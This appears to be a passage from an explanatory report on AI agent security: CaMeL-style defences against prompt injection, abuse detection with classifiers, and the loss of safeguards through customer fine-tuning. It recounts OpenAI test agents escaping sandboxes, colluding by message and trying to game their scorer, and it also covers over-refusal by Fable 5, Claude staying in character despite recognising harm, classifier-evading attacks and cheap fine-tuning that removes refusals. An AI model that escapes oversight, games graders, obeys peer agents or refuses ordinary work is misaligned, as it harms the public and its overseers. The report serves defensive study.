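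### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

A company can divide the work between two models, as Willison proposed in 2023 with the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives only the trusted request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. It stores its answers in variables, which the privileged model can refer to by name but can't read.

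This division does not stop planted text from changing the data a plan uses. Suppose the plan is to send a report to the address given in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs as written but sends the report to the attacker. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes this weakness and proposes a system called CaMeL to fix it.

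In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value that depends on other values inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's policy, then runs the call, blocks it or asks a person.

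For the accounts agent, the privileged model might write this plan:

```
invoice = open_attachment(new_email)
fields  = extract(invoice, "order number, amount, bank account")
order   = find_order(fields.order_number)
if fields.amount == order.amount:
    pay(account=fields.bank_account, amount=order.amount)
else:
    tell_clerk(order)
```

Suppose the invoice contains hidden text with a new bank account and an instruction for the agent to email the company's supplier list to an outside address. The privileged model wrote the plan before anyone opened the invoice, so the hidden text can't add a step that sends the list. The quarantined model, which carries out the "extract" line, reads the hidden text and may be misled by it. But it has no tools, so the worst it can do is return false values for the three fields, such as the attacker's bank account.

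The plan then reaches the payment. The company's policy allows automatic payments only to account numbers from its own supplier records. The label on this account number shows that it came from an email, so the interpreter stops the payment and asks the clerk.

The same rule would block an honest invoice, because the label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. The privileged model can avoid this by writing a plan that ignores the account number on the invoice and looks up the supplier's account in the company's records. But a very strict policy would block even that plan. The order number on the invoice determines which supplier the agent looks up, so the account number still depends partly on a stranger's text.

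A looser policy could accept any account number from the supplier records, however the agent found it. An attacker could then quote another supplier's open order and make the agent pay that supplier too early, which is much less harmful than paying the attacker. Someone at the company has to weigh such cases when writing the policy, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that writing and maintaining policies burdens users.

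### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL fixes which steps the plan can contain, but untrusted text can still influence which of those steps run. If the attacker changes the amount on the invoice, for example, the agent writes to the clerk instead of paying. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering.

Branch steering is a bigger problem for agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard, because the planner has to prepare for every window or message that might appear. In Foerster and colleagues' tests, an average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Label policies also work poorly for these agents, because a click could do anything from closing a window to approving a payment. With this design, the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on a benchmark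 of computer tasks. These problems are another reason for the accounts agent to use the bank's payment interface instead of its website.

Data-flow control also can't help when the user asks the agent to obey a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested a task in which the agent had to read a file and pay as the file instructed. The attack replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and in two runs the agent paid it. CaMeL's developers had seen the same attack succeed and considered it outside the system's scope.

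Open-ended requests, such as "do what this email asks", are generally riskier than precise ones, such as "pay this invoice if it matches its purchase order". AutoDojo sorted the benchmark's banking tasks into three groups by how much the user left to the agent, then attacked an undefended agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time in the most open-ended group and 13.9% of the time in the most precise.

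Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect dependencies between values, and that its procedure for retrying failed plans can gradually leak secret information. They built an alternative and proved its central security property in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists as one of CaMeL's gaps. If the clerk pastes part of a stranger's email into the request, the privileged model reads that text as an instruction.

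Something similar happens when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read job applications from a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The coordinator put a summary of the database's contents into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. A planted instruction in the database could therefore make the messaging agent send the applicants' details to an outsider.

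Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached to data as it passes between agents.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo contains 97 harmless tasks and 35 attack goals. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL originally eliminated nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests confirm the security but find a much larger loss in task performance. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on an adapted version of CaMeL succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. SecureClaw's own design, which lets the agent choose each step as it goes, completed 59, but a few attacks succeeded.

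Garby and colleagues' tests suggest that the label policies account for much of this loss in task completion. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of harmless tasks with the policies off and 37.5% with them on. *SPA* (2026), which tests another data-flow design, reports a similar drop, from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks rejected many plans for using a tool's output in a protected part of a later tool call, as the accounts agent's first plan did.

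Newer designs lose less. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, completed 75% of the banking tasks with its checks always on. Before it reads an untrusted value, Randori can declare in its plan that the value is acceptable for a particular use. This flexibility also let through the two fraudulent payments described above. The system in *APPA* (2026) helps the agent find another way to finish a task after an action is blocked. It stopped all 720 attacks in a different benchmark, AgentThreatBench, and completed up to 76.7% of tasks. On another benchmark, APPA's score dropped to 35.0% without its recovery plans.

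Training has also made models more resistant to attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. None succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, and 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. In the Gray Swan test described earlier, 0.1% of attacks succeeded against the newer Fable 5.1 on the first attempt.

| Defence | Model and test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without the defence |
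|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | GPT-5.5, AgentDojo for groups of agents | 0.0% | 86.6% | Unknown |
| Training alone (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Claude Fable 5, same test | 1.5% | 69.1% | Unknown |
| CaMeL in each agent, no label policies (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | GPT-5.5, same test | 0.0% | 73.2% | 86.6% |
| Multi-CaMeL, no label policies (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | GPT-5.5, same test | 0.0% | 66.0% | 86.6% |
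| CaMeL with label policies (Garby and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, AgentDojo banking | 0.0% | 37.5% | 66.7% (CaMeL without policies) |
| Randori (Garby and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, AgentDojo banking | 0.5% | 75% | Unknown |
| Label checks in *SPA* | AgentDojo | 0.0% | 29.0% | 53.0% |
| *APPA* | Three models, AgentThreatBench | 0.0% | 64.2–76.7% | 90.0–92.5% |

The tests differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. It is also hard to tell how many tasks a model loses through its training, because nobody can test the same model without that training. Fable 5's low score does suggest some loss, because the model refused many harmless tasks but completed 91.1% of those it didn't refuse. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that signs of a prompt-injection test made it refuse too often, in which case real users might see fewer refusals.

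These figures alone are not enough to rule out using CaMeL with GPT-5.5, even though it lowers task completion by 13.4 percentage points and stops no additional attacks. The strongest models now resist AgentDojo's fixed attacks too well for the benchmark to show a difference between them, which is partly why APPA's evaluation left it out. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as general immunity, because a large public competition found successful attacks against every frontier model it tested.

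New attacks can succeed far more often than those in an existing benchmark. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a selection of AgentDojo's original attacks never succeeded against GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, while newly generated ones succeeded 45% of the time. The new tests also used different tasks, so the attacks may not explain the whole increase. With CaMeL, the new attacks succeeded 5% of the time.

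The choice depends on what the agent can do. For an agent that pays suppliers, leaving some tasks to the clerk seems acceptable if it means that text in an invoice can't change the agent's plan. The case is weaker for a general assistant, whose next step often depends on what it has just read. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the tasks CaMeL lost failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. Stronger models generally lost fewer tasks, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

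Few deployers can use CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern yet. In May 2026, McKerchar found no mainstream agent harness that used either, and no production-ready version of CaMeL. Most deployed agents therefore rely on permissions, any sandbox the deployer has switched on, and the model's trained resistance to hostile text.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. No outsider had planted instructions. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards its customers get. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

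The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had access to the internet. They exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get online, and they also used it to leave messages for one another. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and some private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

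Two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

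OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but that they decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI repaired and rebuilt it, then resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had found another way out.

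Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop.

The incident shows that a sandbox's security depends on the services it can reach. Blocking the agents' direct internet access achieved little while they could use a service that had access itself. Separating agents from each other also fails if they can all write to the same place. A company with a hundred agents would have to check whether they can write to shared package stores, databases or logs.

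The agents also trusted each other's messages too readily. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it, but ran it after another agent posted a go-ahead, which is the same mistake as obeying a planted email. Other agents refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics.

OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can drop more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness it uses in its products. But Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. With so many, rare failures will still happen, and if the agents can communicate, one agent's discovery can help all the others.

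OpenAI has since changed how it isolates research agents. According to its technical report, high-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, so that one failure isn't enough to let the code escape. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that remain reachable. It is also adding controls that prevent programs from changing their own network limits, and building tools to stop whole groups of evaluations quickly.

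Automated monitors must now read the agents' written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident.

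Outside organisations also test OpenAI's models, sometimes with internet access or weaker safeguards. OpenAI has announced a review of isolation, credentials and monitoring in these tests, and of when testers should stop.

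## Detecting abuse in ordinary use

Permissions and sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't help when the customer has bad intentions. Suppose a fraudster buys an ordinary subscription and asks a frontier model to copy the layout of a real supplier's invoice but insert a different bank account. The developer has to judge from the traffic which customers are doing harm.

### From a flagged request to a ban

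The first check runs on every request and answer while the model is writing. It has to use little compute because it covers all the traffic, and it has to be fast because the customer is waiting. A classifier scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the system acts when the score passes a threshold, which can mean cutting off a reply partway through.

A second classifier, which takes more compute to run, examines only what the first one flagged. The first can therefore be oversensitive, because a false alarm uses a little extra compute instead of blocking an honest customer's answer.

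Some abuse is visible only across a whole conversation, or across several. A fraudster might ask for an invoice on Monday and a polite email announcing new bank details on Tuesday. A real supplier could make either request. Developers therefore also analyse stored conversations. This can't prevent the first harmful answer, but it may prevent later ones, and it lets developers search old traffic for dangers they have only just learned about. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search through 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm.

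The developer also has to work out which accounts belong together, using clues such as shared network infrastructure or repeated wording. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. The software behind the accounts always requested the same batch of 15 headlines, 3 stories and 15 image descriptions, a pattern that can link accounts with different names.

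Stolen API keys make abuse harder to detect. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from other customers and mixed the malicious requests with the owners' normal traffic. To the developer, the account's owner can look like an honest customer who has turned to crime, and banning the account would cut off the victim.

Human investigators take over the serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they review what the customer was doing, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the safeguards. Their leads come from automated detection, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. In an analysis of cyberattacks, Anthropic counts 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a figure that leaves out any it missed.

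A developer that suspects abuse can refuse one answer, pass the request to a weaker model, ask for proof of identity, close the account or report the customer to the authorities. These responses differ in how much they hurt someone who has done nothing wrong. A refusal is a small inconvenience to an honest user, so software can decide on it alone. A ban could halt a business that depends on the model, and a report to the police could do even more harm, so both need much better evidence.

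### How many flags are correct

A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong about most of the requests it flags, because abuse is rare. Let p be the share of requests that are abusive, d the detection rate (the share of abusive requests that the classifier flags) and f the false-positive rate (the share of legitimate requests that it flags by mistake). The share of flags that are correct is

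p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, and one in 10,000 is abusive. The first check flags 90% of the abusive requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second check confirms 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | Abusive requests | Legitimate requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | – |
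| Flagged by the first check | 900 | 9,999 | 900 / 10,899 ≈ 8% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 855 | 100 | 855 / 955 ≈ 90% |

A developer that banned people after the first check would act on about eleven legitimate requests for every abusive one. After the second check, about one flag in ten is wrong, but the second check also misses 45 more abusive requests, for a total of 145 out of 1,000.

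This improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If both misclassify the same homework questions as weapons research, the second check will uphold far more than 1% of the false flags. If it upheld 20%, only about 30% of the remaining flags would be correct.

The share of correct flags also depends on how common the abuse is. If only one request in a million were abusive, the share after both checks would drop back to about 8%. The rarest kinds of abuse, which include some of the most dangerous, are therefore the hardest to pick out. Developers can't count the abuse they miss, so they can only estimate d by staging attacks on their own systems.

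### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed tests of the live checks it uses against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field, so someone who finds one doesn't have to start again for each question.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Anthropic uses a constitution, a written set of rules about which kinds of content are harmful and which are allowed, to generate large numbers of artificial examples. It trains two classifiers on these examples, along with a large pool of harmless text to reduce false alarms. One classifier checks the customer's request, and the other checks the model's answer as it is generated. When a new threat emerges, staff can change the rules and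 generate new examples without waiting for real cases of abuse.

This version refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, according to its successor's paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). At that refusal rate, a developer would refuse 38,000 of 10 million requests.

Cunningham and colleagues also found two kinds of attack that got through. In one, the attacker scattered a harmful request among harmless material. In the other, the model disguised its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. Attacks like these also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance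 less.

The successor reads each answer together with the question. Running such a classifier on all traffic took 50% more compute than running the old pair, so Anthropic put a much lighter check in front of it. This check, called a linear probe, takes the numbers the model computes internally while it writes, multiplies them by learned weights, and adds up the results to get a score. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, this would take about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe averages its score over neighbouring tokens so that a single alarming word doesn't set it off.

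When the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe and this classifier agreed less often than two ordinary classifiers did. That helps because, as in the calculation above, one can correct the other's mistakes.

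Anthropic ran the finished system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the compute used.

To test security, Anthropic asked outside testers to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it worked on more than five.

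| System in Cunningham and colleagues' tests | Computing cost, relative to the old design | Serious attacks found | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (old design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
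| Probe first, classifier second (final design) | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and clear. The gain in security is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. Testers found one serious attack in 198,000 attempts. They would have found three or four at the old design's rate, so the difference could partly be luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in reasonable detail in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. But experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using substantial effort and automated tools.

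The new architecture also accounts for little of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design and tested it on real traffic, it flagged only 0.073% of that traffic.

Even a flag rate of 0.05% means 5,000 flags in 10 million requests. If one request in 10,000 were abusive and the system caught every one, 4,000 of those flags would still be wrong. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably much rarer than that, so most of the people this system blocks are probably harmless. Many of them may be scientists, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

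### What exposed the abuse

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application and every related exchange. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help with vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic still investigated because the application described civilian researchers who planned to work at a military institute.

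The investigators found a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform disguised its customers' locations and used a service that keeps no record of requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed the authorities and other AI companies.

The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new identities to develop a version of the platform that sent sensitive biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator had described the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The classifier had stopped the forbidden request immediately, but by then the platform had dozens of users, and the ban only briefly interrupted it.

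Anthropic caught a weapons group in northern Yemen much later in the group's work. The group used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all, because the group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions so that none revealed the whole project. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. By the time Anthropic banned it, the group had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

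A single developer may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which introduces the company's February threat report, mentions a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. People who run such operations typically also use websites and social media accounts, which an AI developer can't monitor directly.

Developers can partly make up for this by sharing what they know. Anthropic found an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya after OpenAI told it about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. The operator asked for 50 posts at a time and wanted them to look like ordinary people's spontaneous opinions. The operator used the same template for shop advertisements, so the requests would have been hard to distinguish from routine marketing. Anthropic found no sign that the posts had reached a real audience.

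In another case, a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner exposed a Russian operation that used Claude to write daily material for a radio station in the Central African Republic, which was already broadcasting it.

### Harm that no single request reveals

A Chinese app studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, although the studio advertised the service as fully human. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companionship app. According to Anthropic, no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

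In its written reasoning, Claude recognised the harm in a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some where users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, but it stayed in character. A monitor that read this reasoning might have raised an alarm earlier.

Other customers deliberately break harmful work into innocent parts. An Iranian developer of spying software asked Claude for openly malicious help, and Claude refused nine times out of ten. In later sessions, the developer split the work into smaller tasks, and the safeguards worked less consistently. In a Russian case, a procurement manager asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers. Each request was ordinary, but together they served a scheme to evade European trade controls.

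Analyzing whole conversations helps with such cases, but only if the developer still has the conversations and can tell which accounts belong together. The customer can respond by spreading the work over more accounts or companies, but then someone has to put the pieces back together, and each model has less of the context.

Sometimes even the complete record isn't enough to determine whether use is abusive, because the work is dual-use: the same knowledge can help or harm. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude in work on toxins, largely with medical aims. Related substances have become medicines, but some of the work could have produced incapacitating agents. The biology classifier allowed most of it by design, because it was meant to prevent novices from obtaining known weapons.

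Anthropic concludes that it can't both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical fields, where a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent. Security research has the same problem. A consultant hired to test a company's defences and a criminal who wants to break in both need to know which flaws in the company's software they can exploit. If they send the same text, even a better classifier can't tell them apart, so the developer needs to know who is asking.

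### Verified and restricted access

Under verified access, a developer checks who a customer is and what they do, and then relaxes particular filters for them. A security consultant, for example, might have to prove their identity and employer before the model will help them exploit a software flaw. Abuse should be rarer among people who have passed the check, so loosening a filter for them should let through less harm than loosening it for everyone.

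In April 2026, Anthropic restricted a whole model in this way, withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* names Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco among the partners that got access. They could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had anything comparable.

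In June, Anthropic released two successors with the same weights. Mythos 5 went to the existing partners, a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026), with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for a few biology researchers that removes the biology and chemistry filters but keeps the cybersecurity filters, according to SecurityBrief Asia. This follows the principle of least privilege, because biology researchers don't need help with hacking.

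Everyone else got Fable 5, which has strict filters. According to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, the filters cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and the building of advanced AI. When a filter flags a request, Fable 5 can either refuse it or hand it to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice when the weaker model is answering.

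An honest user loses less from a weaker answer than from a refusal, which may be why Anthropic set the filters so broadly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch in the first days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said the switch happened in under 5% of sessions. That is far more than the 0.05% of requests that Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged, even allowing for sessions that contain many requests.

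Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, rather than delay the release by weeks or months to refine the filter. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In tests, the August update reduced switches on biology questions by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now usually get through.

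Professional biologists gained much less. Fable 5 still routes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology filters. People who can't pass the checks, or whose country Anthropic doesn't serve, remain blocked even if their work is legitimate.

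Limiting people to weaker models seems to reduce the harm they can do. In one case in the September threat report, a researcher in an unsupported region exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about dangerous forms of bird flu. The classifiers on the stronger models confined this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the weakest class available. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help. The company is judging its own safeguards, but its estimate fits what it knows of those models, which can't do expert-level biology research. The protection will weaken if the fallback models keep improving.

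Verified accounts also attract thieves. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. It stole several companies' API keys from one supplier but never reached the model. A check at sign-up is weak evidence of who is using the account a month later, so the developer still has to monitor the account and the customer has to protect its credentials.

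On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. By pausing, Anthropic avoids the choice it faced with Fable 5 between blocking most of a scientific field and letting too much through.

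The company also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, for similar reasons. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as wanting time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Customers can still use existing models under both decisions, so the current filters still have to work. Other developers can also keep releasing models.

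### The cost to privacy

A developer can't analyse conversations it hasn't kept. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it adopted a policy of keeping all traffic on these models, and on future models of similar or greater ability, for 30 days. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the policy also applies when customers reach the models through another company's service. If the manufacturer's accounts agent ran on Fable 5, Anthropic would hold copies of suppliers' invoices and bank details for 30 days, although the suppliers never agreed to this.

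Forrester objects that the policy places safety monitoring next to possible government visibility. Once the records exist, an official may ask for them, and a customer with trade secrets or political opponents has reason to worry about who will read them. Anthropic's own threat report lends this concern some support. In it, Anthropic writes that AI providers can see threats that governments can't, that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets with defensive value, and that it has shared findings with authorities. Those findings concern people Anthropic suspected of serious misuse, but investigators first had to look at their conversations to find out.

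Anthropic replies that it won't use the retained data to train new models or for anything unrelated to safety. It says it needs the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false positives. The Yemen case supports the claim about detection, since nobody could have understood that project from one session. The claim about false positives is also plausible, because staff can't correct a filter's mistakes without seeing what it wrongly blocked.

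This is a good case for keeping some records, but it doesn't fully answer Forrester. A court can order a company to hand over data, whatever the company has promised about its use. Deleting the data after 30 days limits how much there is to hand over, though investigators may need to keep some of it longer.

Better classifiers would reduce one part of the loss of privacy, because staff would read fewer legitimate requests. In the calculation above, staff would read 9,999 legitimate requests if they read everything the first check flagged, but 100 if they read only what was still flagged after the second.

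## Customer fine-tuning and the loss of safeguards

A developer tests a model before release and then monitors how customers use it. Fine-tuning happens between these two steps. The customer trains the model further and then uses a version that the original tests did not cover.

### From uploaded examples to a private model

Suppose the manufacturer wants its accounts agent to sort invoices into 300 internal account codes. Explaining the codes in every prompt would make each request longer and more expensive, so it instead uploads 2,000 past invoices, with the codes its clerks chose, to a fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. The customer picks a base model, the number of passes over the data and a few other settings. When training ends, it gets an address where it can send requests to the tuned model,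 which stays on the provider's machines. AWS, for example, trains a separate copy of the base model that only the customer can use.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. A cheaper method trains only a small set of numbers, called an adapter, and combines it with the original weights. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that uses a common type of adapter called LoRA. If W is one of the model's large tables of weights, the tuned model uses

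W′ = W + BA,

where B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one, and multiplying them gives a table the size of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a narrow side of 16, A and B together hold 131,072, which is less than 1% as many. Even so, an adapter can change the model's behaviour a great deal, because it affects every token the model writes.

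The manufacturer uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the uploaded answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer instead supplies prompts and a grader. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the model writes several answers to each prompt, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This complicates safety checks, because the uploaded file may contain no answers to screen. The scores shape what the model learns, so the provider also has to examine the grader.

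### What customers can tune in December 2026

The services mostly offer older or smaller models, and OpenAI is closing its own service. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. In July it also excluded those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 it will accept no new jobs through its self-serve platform. Tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will normally stop working on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning supported only o4-mini, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed for shutdown in October.

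Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models through its cloud. In May 2026, it announced general availability of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, but access is "gated", so customers can't simply sign up. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a February post by davevoutila (2026) on a Microsoft blog, reports that Microsoft has extended training on those two models for existing customers.

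Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash as generally available from 20 November 2026. The notes describe the newer Gemini 4 models in detail but don't list tuning among their features.

Anthropic's models are now almost unavailable for customer fine-tuning. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku from 2024, in a single region. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, that model had entered "Legacy" status in that region in March, which rules out new tuning jobs, and AWS retired it in September. Unless AWS has since added another, its customers can no longer tune any Claude model. They can still tune Amazon's own Nova models.

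### Why refusals are easily lost

A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text, from which it learns chemistry, programming and how fraudsters write. The model learns to refuse harmful requests in a much shorter stage near the end of training. This stage changes what the model tends to do with its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so a little further training can be enough to reverse the change. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a model's answers. A model that usually starts a refusal with "I can't help" may have learned little about what to do if its answer starts differently.

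Ordinary fine-tuning also does nothing to preserve refusals, because it scores the model only on how well it reproduces the customer's answers. Every request in the manufacturer's 2,000 examples gets an immediate and helpful answer, and the training does not penalize the model for also becoming more willing to help a forger.

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it follow almost any harmful instruction. The researchers also tested popular datasets of harmless questions and answers, one of which raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered from roughly 5% to roughly 30%. The effect was smaller than with harmful data,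 but it shows that customers can weaken a model's safeguards without intending to.

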